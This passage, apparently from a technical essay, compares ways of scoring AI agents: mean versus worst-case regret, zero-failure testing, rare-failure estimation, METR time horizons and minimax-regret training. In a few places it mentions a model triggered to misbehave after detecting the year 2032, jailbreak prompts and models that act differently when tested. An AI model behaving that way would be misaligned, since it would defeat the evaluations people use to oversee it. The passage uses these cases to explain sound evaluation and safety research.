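$M_r$ is the ordinary mean when $r = 1$ and the *harmonic mean* when $r = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $r$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $r$ falls towards minus infinity. The harmonic mean is 0.30 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.62 for C. A scores higher than B only when $r$ is above about 0.66.

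How an agent will be used sometimes determines the exponent. If scores are chances of success and the agent can retry each task until it succeeds, it needs $1/s_i$ attempts on average at task $i$. A needs 10 attempts on T4 and averages 3.3 per task, while B averages 1.5. Ranking by the harmonic mean is the same as ranking by the average number of attempts. If the agent must instead succeed on all four tasks with one attempt at each, its chance is the product of its scores (0.08 for A and 0.21 for B), which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Retrying makes sense only if a failed attempt does no lasting harm, so the harmonic mean is a poor criterion when tasks contain traps.

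Unlike the other rules here, these means depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every score would put A ahead on the harmonic mean, by 10.71 to 10.67, so a score of 0 must represent something definite, such as complete failure. These means also treat chance within a task differently from variation between tasks. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on each of two tasks has a harmonic mean of 0.5. An agent that always succeeds on the first task and always fails on the second has a harmonic mean of 0, although it succeeds just as often overall. This difference is justified if someone depends on the second task, but not if only the total number of successes counts.

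**A limit on regret** keeps the average but restricts which agents can win. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this in 1952 for people who have a probability distribution but don't fully trust it. The evaluator chooses the option with the highest mean among those whose largest possible loss stays below a limit. With regret as the loss and equal weights, a limit of 0.50 excludes A, whose largest regret is 0.55, and selects B. A limit of 0.60 selects A. Luce and Raiffa say the limit should depend on one's confidence in the distribution. The limit may be the easiest parameter in these rules to discuss with someone who will use the agent, because it is a shortfall on an actual task.

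## What can each criterion show about reliability?

A mean score doesn't show how often, or how badly, an agent falls short, but it limits both. Let $e$ be an agent's weighted mean regret, and let $q$ be the share of the weight on tasks where its regret is at least $t$. Those tasks alone add at least $qt$ to the mean, and no task adds less than zero, so

$$q \ \le\ \frac{e}{t}$$

By Markov's inequality, if the mean regret is 0.01, at most 2% of the weight can have a regret of 0.50 or more, and at most 1% can have a regret of 1. The bound is the best possible without more information, because an agent that fails completely on 1% of the weight and is perfect elsewhere has a mean regret of exactly 0.01.

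With equal weights on the four tasks of the running example, A's mean regret is 0.1625 and B's is 0.2125. By Markov's inequality, A can have a regret of 0.50 or more on at most 32.5% of the weight, and B on at most 42.5%. The true figures are 25% for A, which has a regret of 0.55 on T4, and zero for B, whose regret never exceeds 0.30. Someone comparing only the bounds would wrongly conclude that A is less prone to large failures. The bounds are useful when only a mean has been reported, but an evaluator who has the separate scores should use those.

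### When the conditions change

The weights in a test describe one mix of tasks, but an agent will often face a different mix. If no task's weight grows by more than a factor of $M$, each task's contribution to the mean regret grows by at most the same factor, so a mean regret of $e$ on the test becomes at most $Me$. For example, an agent with a mean regret of 0.01 on the test will have a mean regret of at most 0.05 if no kind of task becomes more than five times as common.

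If a change in the task distribution can multiply each task's weight by at most $M$, the highest possible mean regret is a tail average, the mean regret over the worst $1/M$ of the original tasks. This maximum is reached by giving tasks $M$ times their old weight, starting with the largest regret and working down until the weights add up to 1. The remaining tasks get no weight.

| Largest increase in weight ($M$) | A: bound $Me$ | A: worst mean regret | B: bound $Me$ | B: worst mean regret |
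|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A has the better guarantee if no task's weight can more than double, and B has it if weights can grow by more than that. At $M = 4$ all the weight can move to one task, so the tail average equals the largest regret. The fraction in a tail average determines how large a change in the task mix it covers. An evaluator who chooses the worst 10% protects users whose mix of work makes no task more than ten times as common as in the test.

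For rare tasks, $M$ can be very large. If an unusual kind of request makes up one in a million requests during testing and one in ten later, $M$ is 100,000, and a mean regret of 0.01 guarantees nothing. No finite $M$ covers a task that the test left out. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, say that one reason to care about failures too rare to appear in training is that a change in the inputs can make them common. This is especially likely if an adversary chooses the change, as people do when they write "jailbreak" prompts to get around a language model's training.

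### A test without failures

An agent with failure rate $p$ has probability $(1-p)^n$ of passing $n$ independent runs without a failure. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$ this is 4.9%, so 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is close to $3/n$. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

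The 95% confidence level describes the method. An evaluator who declares a failure rate "below 1%" whenever 300 runs produce no failures will do so for at most about 5% of the agents whose rate is 1% or higher. The probability that a particular agent's rate is below 1% also depends on how plausible the various failure rates were before the test.

A single failure in the 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would need roughly 475 runs with only one failure to bring it below 1%. The evaluator should also fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until they get 300 runs in a row without a failure will eventually succeed with any agent that fails 1% of the time.

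The independence of the runs matters just as much. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Repeating a task then adds no information, so success on all ten tasks shows only that the agent fails on less than about 26% of tasks.

Even a large test may be small compared with later use. An agent that fails once in a million runs has a 74% chance of passing 300,000 runs without a failure. If people then use it 10 million times, it will fail about ten times. As Wu and Hilton point out, a sample much smaller than $1/p$, where $p$ is the failure rate, nearly always contains no failures, so we can't use it to distinguish a failure rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

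All these figures apply only to the distribution the runs were sampled from. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of clean runs in which the year appears to be 2026 would show how it behaves in 2032.

### Succeeding several times in a row

Two agents with the same mean can differ greatly when they have to repeat their successes. Suppose both succeed in half of all runs:

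| | One run | Eight successes in a row | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The first agent suits someone who can find out which tasks it handles and use it only for those. The second suits someone who can recognize a success and try again after a failure.

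Two agents with the same mean success rate $s$ can differ only so much in how often they succeed $k$ times in a row. On a task where an agent succeeds with probability $p$, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. The average of $p^k$ over tasks is at most $s$, because $p^k$ is never more than $p$. It is at least $s^k$, because $p^k$ curves upwards as a function of $p$, so variation between tasks can only raise the average. With $s = 0.99$, eight successes in a row happen between 92% and 99% of the time. For a hundred in a row the range is 37% to 99%, so even a very high mean leaves long-run reliability quite uncertain.

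Two runs per task can show where in the range an agent lies, but one run can't. In the example, the first agent succeeds on both runs for 50% of tasks, and the second does so for 25%.

### Searching for the worst case

A worst-case score is a claim about every task in a class. Testing a sample of tasks can't establish that score, because the sample may not include the worst one. An evaluator can look for upper and lower bounds on the true minimum.

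A search for failures can set an upper limit on an agent's minimum score. If somebody finds a task on which the agent scores 0.10, the minimum is at most 0.10, however well the agent does on other tasks. When chance affects the result, one failed run shows only that the agent can fail, and estimating its score on that task takes repeated runs. A search that finds no failures gives no lower limit, since a better search might have found one. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against the failures one search method finds generally gives poor protection against failures that other methods find.

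A lower limit requires a proof that covers the whole class. If the class is small and the agent makes no random choices, checking every case is a proof. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) describes a program that reads 100 bits, of which only the first ten affect its output. Trying all 1,024 settings of those ten bits establishes what the program can do. Someone who didn't know that the other 90 bits don't matter would have to check about $10^{30}$ inputs.

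Knowing how quickly scores can change also helps. Suppose traffic ranges from 0 (empty roads) to 1 (a standstill), and a driver's score changes by at most half as much as traffic does. If we test at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, every traffic level is within 0.05 of a test, so the true minimum is at most 0.025 below the lowest tested score. Without that limit on the rate of change, the eleven tests don't show how low scores could fall between the tested levels. A trap can easily break such a limit, because one slightly different turn may ruin the whole trip.

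A proof's usefulness also depends on the class of environments it covers. If a self-driving car is proved to score at least 0.60 on every dry road, its minimum over all roads may still be 0.

Dominance ranks two agents under every weighting, but both may be inadequate. An agent that scores 0.02 everywhere strictly dominates one that scores 0.01 everywhere. In the running example, B dominates C, yet neither reaches 0.65 on T4.

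Dominance is more informative when something is already known about one of the agents. If C has a proven minimum of 0.55 over a class of tasks and B dominates C on the whole class, B's minimum is also at least 0.55. This could be useful for a new version of a program that people already trust, provided that the comparison covers every task in the class, not only those tested.

### When the average is as slow as the worst case

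An average and a worst case nearly coincide in one setting. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, study an algorithm's running time on inputs of length $n$. They give each input $x$ a weight of $2^{-K(x)}$, the same preference for short descriptions that Legg and Hutter use for environments. With these weights, the average running time of any algorithm that always finishes is of the same order as its longest.

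The proof uses the fact that an algorithm's worst input has a short description:

1. For each $n$, run the algorithm on every input of length $n$ and find the first one on which it takes the longest time, $T(n)$.
2. Define a new distribution that moves all the weight of the inputs of length $n$ onto this one input.
3. A program that knows the algorithm can compute this distribution from below, to any accuracy. The weights $2^{-K(x)}$ are at least a constant fraction, $1/c$, of the weights in any distribution of this kind.
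4. The worst input therefore has at least $1/c$ of the original weight for its length, so the average running time is at least $T(n)/c$. It can't exceed $T(n)$.

For example, simple quicksort is slowest on lists that are already in order. These lists are easy to describe, so they get a large weight, and its average running time becomes proportional to $n^2$, as in the worst case.

The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $n$, but it can be huge, because it grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the worst inputs. If $c$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million, then for a list of a million items $n^2$ is $10^{12}$ and the theorem guarantees an average of at least about a million steps. Quicksort already needs about $n \log n$ steps, or 20 million, for a list that size in random order. For this $c$, the guarantee is informative only for lists of more than about 26 million items.

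Li and Vitanyi conclude that worst cases matter in practice. They reason that an input from any simple computable source probably has a weight close to $2^{-K(x)}$. This doesn't quite follow, because a source of randomly ordered lists is also simple, and quicksort is fast on nearly everything it produces. Such a source almost never generates the few lists that raise the average running time. Their conclusion is more convincing for the lists that programs actually sort, which, as they point out, are often sorted or nearly sorted already.

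The weights $2^{-K(x)}$ are also impossible to compute. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) uses a time-limited version. If certain problems are as hard as most theorists believe, this version plays the same universal role among the distributions that a fast program can sample from.

### An environment that contradicts the agent

The same idea gives a weaker result for agents. What follows is an original derivation, not a theorem from Li and Vitanyi's paper.

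For any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, we can build an environment that runs its own copy of $\pi$ on the history so far. In each round, it gives the full reward for any action except the one $\pi$ would take. The policy scores 0, and an agent that always avoids the action $\pi$ would take scores 1, so the regret of $\pi$ is 1. This environment isn't a trap, because an agent can start earning rewards in any round.

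To describe the environment, one needs the program for $\pi$ and a short wrapper of $b$ bits that runs it and withholds the reward. Its weight under $2^{-K}$ is therefore at least $2^{-(K(\pi)+b)}$, and so

$$\text{mean regret of } \pi \ \ge\ 2^{-(K(\pi)+b)}$$

With a 20-bit wrapper, a 10-bit policy has a mean regret of at least about one in a billion. For a million-bit policy, the lower bound is $2^{-1{,}000{,}020}$, which is effectively zero. A complex agent can therefore fail completely in an environment without visibly changing its average regret. Choosing at random protects the agent only partly, because with two actions the environment can reward whichever one the policy is less likely to take, and the regret is still at least 0.50.

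The result is weaker than Li and Vitanyi's because scores cannot exceed 1, while running times grow without limit. For long enough inputs, that growth matters more than any constant factor.

The weighting probably also underestimates how likely these environments are. It treats a copy of the agent as if its bits were chosen at random, but programs are easy to copy. An opponent who owns the same chess program as the agent can run it and look for games that it loses.

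A low average regret gives a worst-case guarantee for simple environments. An environment that takes $K$ bits to describe has a weight of at least $2^{-K}$ in the average, so an agent with mean regret $e$ has regret of at most $e \cdot 2^K$ in that environment. If $e$ is one in a million, the limit is about 0.001 at 10 bits and 0.03 at 15, and there is no guarantee at 20.

Traps limit which environments the guarantee can cover. Suppose one environment rewards only agents that start by going left, and its mirror image rewards only those that start by going right. If each takes $k$ bits to describe, every policy has a mean regret of at least $2^{-k}$, because a first move that earns rewards in one environment forfeits them in the other. The guarantee therefore can't cover environments of $k$ bits or more, however good the agent is.

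### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Sampling $n$ runs without a failure can show that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, but this bound may not be nearly low enough if conditions change. A failure with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would still have a probability of only one in a million if conditions made the inputs that cause it a million times as common. Confirming by sampling that a failure rate is as low as $10^{-12}$ would take about 3 trillion runs without a failure. ARC is researching whether someone who can see inside a neural network could estimate such a rate with less work. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an early statement of the problem, looked for methods that don't depend on finding inputs on which an AI behaves badly.

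Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating the probability of rare failures on small language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model chose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. For each model and each of eight kinds of random input, they picked 256 of these outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as estimated from about 4 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually not have produced the chosen output even once.

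Their most accurate methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the failure is common and corrects for the change. Suppose a failure occurs on one input in a million. An evaluator could draw those inputs half the time and count each failure as two millionths of a failure. A thousand draws would then contain about 500 failures and give an estimate of about one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference presentation, also deliberately samples rare outputs, using methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

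Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure, so if no search can find them, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton's alternative examines the numbers inside the model just before it chooses its output. It splits each sample's numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This method was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. It also assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false for the inputs that cause the failure.

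*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how independence can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating each event's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while seeing the catastrophe itself would take around $10^{18}$. But the smaller number is enough only if the events are independent. If they always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

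ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose the known structure of a program suggests an average output of 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate adjusts for only those 100 inputs and stays close to 0 until someone supplies a structural reason to expect more. This requirement seems too strict if the input distribution is fixed, because 100 random inputs are good evidence about the rest. It makes more sense if the inputs may change later, or if a capable system might recognize a test and behave differently.

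ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling for the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) support this for one simple kind of network, wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random connection weights. An MLP passes numbers through a series of layers, and its width is the number of units in each. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, correlations and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network.

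For wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they prove that the method can match the accuracy of sampling in less time, by a factor equal to the width, when the required error is small enough. In experiments on rare events, they used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695. At such probabilities, sampling is worse than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

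The result doesn't yet apply to the networks people use. With eight hidden layers instead of four, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. ARC has since opened a contest to improve on the method, starting with networks of this depth. The networks also have random weights, whereas training creates structure that the method doesn't track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests supplying "advice" about that structure and updating it at every step of training, but nobody has made this work for trained networks in general.

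The accuracy guarantee is an average over random networks, so it allows large errors on a few of them, and a trained network may be one of those few. Wu and colleagues expect that handling adversarially chosen networks will require access to the process that selected them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by an ARC researcher, gives a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If somebody scrambled a network this way, access to its weights wouldn't help. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure appear during training, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that estimate.

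Real inputs are a further difficulty, because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. According to the overview, evaluators must learn this by observation, but the ban on extrapolating from samples still applies to the model itself. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, the organization's executive director, puts the chance of finding explanations of trained networks with reasonable resources below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

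## How do rankings of real agents change with the criterion?

In the running example, different agents rank first by the mean and by the minimum because A's scores are so uneven. Whether the rankings of real agents also change depends on how uneven their scores are, and an evaluation has to keep enough detail to show that unevenness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that most evaluations of AI agents focus on mean success rates. A few studies do allow a comparison, because they either apply several criteria to the same runs or train agents for different criteria.

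### Averages over random environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run. Nobody can compute the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, but writing programs at random, bit by bit, favours short ones in much the same way. Legg and Veness therefore generated random programs, used each one as an environment, and took the plain average of an agent's rewards. (An environment that many programs describe gets somewhat more weight this way than its shortest program alone would give it.)

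They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and each program ran twice, the second time with all its rewards negated, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

The simplest learner, Freq, records the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) also learn which actions work best after which observations. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, or fewer for MC-AIXI because it is slow. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, from worst to best: random choice, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI.

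In shorter trials every learner scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's model takes a long time to learn, like the explorer that catches up only at round 640. Changing the reference machine had less effect. The results stayed qualitatively the same with 2, 10 or 20 values per memory cell instead of 5, and with the order of the reward and the observation reversed. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of machine, but these are all small variations on one machine, and Legg and Veness say that others need testing.

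Ranking agents by their minimum score over these environments would tie them all, because some BF programs give a reward of −100 whatever the agent does. The same tie occurs when the minimum is taken over all computable environments.

In a test that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues published in the same year, humans did no better than a simple Q-learning program, which shows how much the class of environments matters. The environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random transitions between them. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people.

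### Weights chosen by an opponent

Legg and Veness tried many settings for each agent and reported the best, which in effect scores the best case over settings. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, object that this common practice hides how hard an algorithm is to use. They instead drew the settings at random from fixed ranges in every trial, so an algorithm that works only after careful tuning scores poorly.

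The study compared 11 learning algorithms on 15 environments, with 10,000 trials for each combination of algorithm and environment, or 1.65 million in all. The environments were small and included balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and four versions of a pinball game. If every environment had equal weight, pinball would count four times, which is the problem that motivates the copying axiom.

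Jordan and colleagues take the weights from a game between two players. One player picks an algorithm. The other picks an environment and a reference algorithm to make the first player's choice look as bad as possible. The payoff is the probability that a random run of the chosen algorithm does at least as well as a random run of the reference algorithm in that environment. The second player's equilibrium probabilities become the weights, and each algorithm's final score is its weighted mean payoff.

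The result is an average whose weights come from worst-case reasoning. If we apply the method to agents A, B and C, using their raw scores as payoffs, the opponent puts all the weight on T4, where the highest score is B's 0.60. The averages for A, B and C are then 0.10, 0.60 and 0.55, the same as their minimum scores. Including T4 twice would not change the result, but adding a new agent could change the ranking, because the weights depend on which agents take part.

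Five of the eleven algorithms show the pattern of results:

| Algorithm | Place | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| Q-Parl2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| AC-Parl2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Sarsa(λ)-s | 4 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| PPO | 11 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.17 |

The three "Parl2" algorithms automatically adjust how strongly each new experience changes what they have learned. Jordan and colleagues report that all 11 algorithms come close to the best possible performance when tuned well, so comparing their best cases would hardly distinguish them. The algorithms differ mainly in how often a run goes badly wrong, which is rare for the Parl2 versions.

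Only the top two algorithms are clearly ahead of the rest. We can't tell the order from third place to eleventh from the intervals, so PPO's last place means little. In the environments with continuous states, all the algorithms used simple linear formulas to estimate values, so the result is even weaker evidence about PPO with a neural network.

Jordan and colleagues also repeated a smaller version of the evaluation 1,000 times to see how often various 95% intervals were wrong. With 10 trials per pair, intervals from the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, failed 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Their own most cautious intervals never failed, but they identified only a third of the differences between pairs of algorithms, even with 10,000 trials. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 trials. Evaluators of large AI models usually run far fewer, so some apparent changes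 in rank between criteria will be noise.

### Raising the required success rate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at about 110 minutes, meaning that o3 is expected to succeed half the time on tasks of that length. It also found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

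In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its chance of success at every task length. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities. Both horizons come from the same runs, so they differ only in the criterion.

Let $h$ be the 50% horizon, $t$ the length of a task and $p$ the model's chance of completing it. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses can be written as

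$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}$$

where $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ makes the left side 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $h \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$. Two invented models show what can happen:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline ($\beta = 0.6$) | 16 h | 3 h 14 min | 5 min |
| Steep decline ($\beta = 1.2$) | 8 h | 3 h 36 min | 34 min |

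The first model has the longer horizon at 50% success but the shorter one at 80%. The curves cross at four-hour tasks, which both models complete 77% of the time. If the two values of $\beta$ were equal, the same model would have the longer horizon at every success rate and the higher fitted chance of success at every task length.

Real models seem closer to the case of equal slopes. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's tasks, Witkin notes that 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons but have grown at a similar rate. The stricter criterion may still have changed the order of models with similar horizons.

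METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This is plausible, but the horizons of the two invented models differ by only 22 minutes at 80% and sevenfold at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in fifty is impossible because of a design mistake, no model can complete more than 98% of the tasks.

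A 50% success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. METR makes six runs per task, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only 1.6% of tasks. Someone who needs success every time could rely on it for about a third of these tasks, while someone who can recognize a success and retry could get up to two thirds done.

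### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR labels any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with the task set it was using in mid-2026. To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The set had too few tasks that the model couldn't do, so the data hardly limited how high its horizon might be.

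METR added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives that result as roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of the range METR could measure. An 80% horizon is less affected by this problem because it falls at shorter task lengths, where there are more tasks. The stricter criterion may therefore be more reliable for comparing a model near the edge of the range with others.

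Changing the tasks also changes the levels. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimates shifted somewhat, but most stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the length of the longest tasks is partly estimated.

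The models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. All of these models would score very low on a minimum over kinds of task, even while their horizons on software tasks keep growing.

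Naam makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Witkin's critique suggests that one reason may be that few of METR's original tasks penalize mistakes, so they probably contain fewer traps than real projects do.

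### Repeating the same task

Rabanser and colleagues measured how repeatable success is. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used 26 of its original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

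Evaluators often summarize repeated runs in two ways. *Pass@k* is a best-case measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, while *pass^k* is a worst-case measure that requires all $k$ to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between the two, because models that could solve a task often failed on some runs.

They also propose a measure of *outcome consistency* that is meant to be independent of ability. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, consistency is the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over tasks. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. This can reverse a ranking by success:

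| | Mean success | Five successes in a row | Consistency over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 59% | 0.64 |

The second agent is better by either count of successes, but the first is more consistent. Even an agent that fails every time gets full marks for consistency. The measure is also noisy with only five runs, and an agent that tosses a fair coin on every task would average a consistency score of 0.20 instead of 0.

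The order of the models did change on this measure. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although larger models generally did better on calibration (whether their stated confidence matched their success rate), robustness and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. Failing consistently also raises a model's score, so a small model's high consistency doesn't show that people can depend on it for more tasks.

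The robustness measure can also rank a less accurate model higher. It divides a model's accuracy under altered conditions, such as reworded instructions, by its accuracy under normal ones. A model that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, while one that stays at 40% scores 1. The models still differed more under rewording than under technical faults. Most coped well when a tool returned an error, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently.

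Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of each model's confidence. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy on the tasks rose much more. How high agents score therefore depends heavily on the criterion. Rabanser and colleagues note that their comparison covers only two benchmarks and one way of connecting the models to tools on each, and that another set-up could give different reliability profiles.

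The overall score leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. But the separate safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times the mean severity of violations, where low-severity violations count 0.25 and high-severity ones count 1. A model that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of them. Anyone worried about disasters needs to know how many high-severity violations each model committed.

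### Training for the mean or for the largest regret

The comparisons so far changed only how already trained agents were scored. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) changed the criterion used in training. It studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

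Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner has zero regret in those mazes and a regret of at most 1 in the rest, so its mean regret is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once mean regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, this mouse meets the criterion when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 1%, it could meet the criterion and then fail every time in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner.

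Limiting the largest regret rules this out. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy has no regret in any maze. Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze and every mix of mazes. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't tell its environments apart. In the example with two doors, every policy has a largest regret of at least 0.275.

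Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple grid worlds. The first was the maze with the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes, so the mouse might learn to collect far more than it needed. The standard method, *domain randomization*, trains on mazes drawn from a fixed distribution and maximizes average return. The regret-based methods keep a collection of mazes where the agent's regret seems highest and train on those. One of them, ACCEL, also creates new mazes by making small changes to the ones in the collection.

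They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and tested the trained agents on mazes where the two goals conflict. Agents trained on the average failed in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of training mazes contained the conflict, and in the dish world until about 1% did. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The agents trained on the average still did well in ordinary mazes, so a mean over the training mix would hardly have revealed the difference.

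The advantage depended on knowing the best attainable return. The strongest method combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of that return, and it generalized correctly in all three worlds at every positive $\alpha$ they tested. Nobody has such a calculation for complex tasks, so they also tried an estimate based on the highest return the agent had ever achieved in each maze. Suppose the best attainable return is 1, but the agent has never got more than 0.3 and now gets 0.2. The estimated regret is 0.1 and the true regret is 0.8, so training may pass over the maze that the agent most needs to practise. In the keys world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than training on the average.

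The regret-based methods also need some mazes that show the conflict. When no training maze showed it, ACCEL could still succeed if its changes to the mazes could move the cheese away from the corner, but not if they always left it there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the rewards correctly reflect the intended goal in the rare mazes, but in real applications, designers may well have got the rewards wrong in exactly those cases.

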